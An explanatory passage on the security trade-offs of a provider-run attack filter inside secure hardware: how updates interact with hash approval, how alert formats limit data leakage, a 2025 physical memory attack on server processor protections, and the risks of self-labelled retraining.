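Updates are a particular problem for a filter that learns from attacks. Every change to the program changes its hash, so the customer has to approve it again. An engineer may be able to retrain a filter in under an hour, but a bank could take weeks to approve the result. The customer could approve the program once and let the provider load new filter settings as data. But then the provider could load a filter that searched for a competitor's product plans instead of malware, without changing the program's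 hash.

Restricting what an alert can contain limits how much such a filter could leak. If an alert has eight possible categories and four levels of severity, it carries at most five bits of information, since 8 × 4 = 32 = 2⁵. A thousand alerts could still carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of text, so the customer would also need to watch how many alerts the filter sent.

In 2025 researchers defeated the hardware protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors by attaching an inexpensive device to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud company's staff have.

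A provider could retrain its filter inside the secure hardware, using text that nobody reads. But without customers' help, the only labels would come from the filter or another model. This self-labelling can teach the filter to repeat its own mistakes, and nobody would be able to read the examples to find them.
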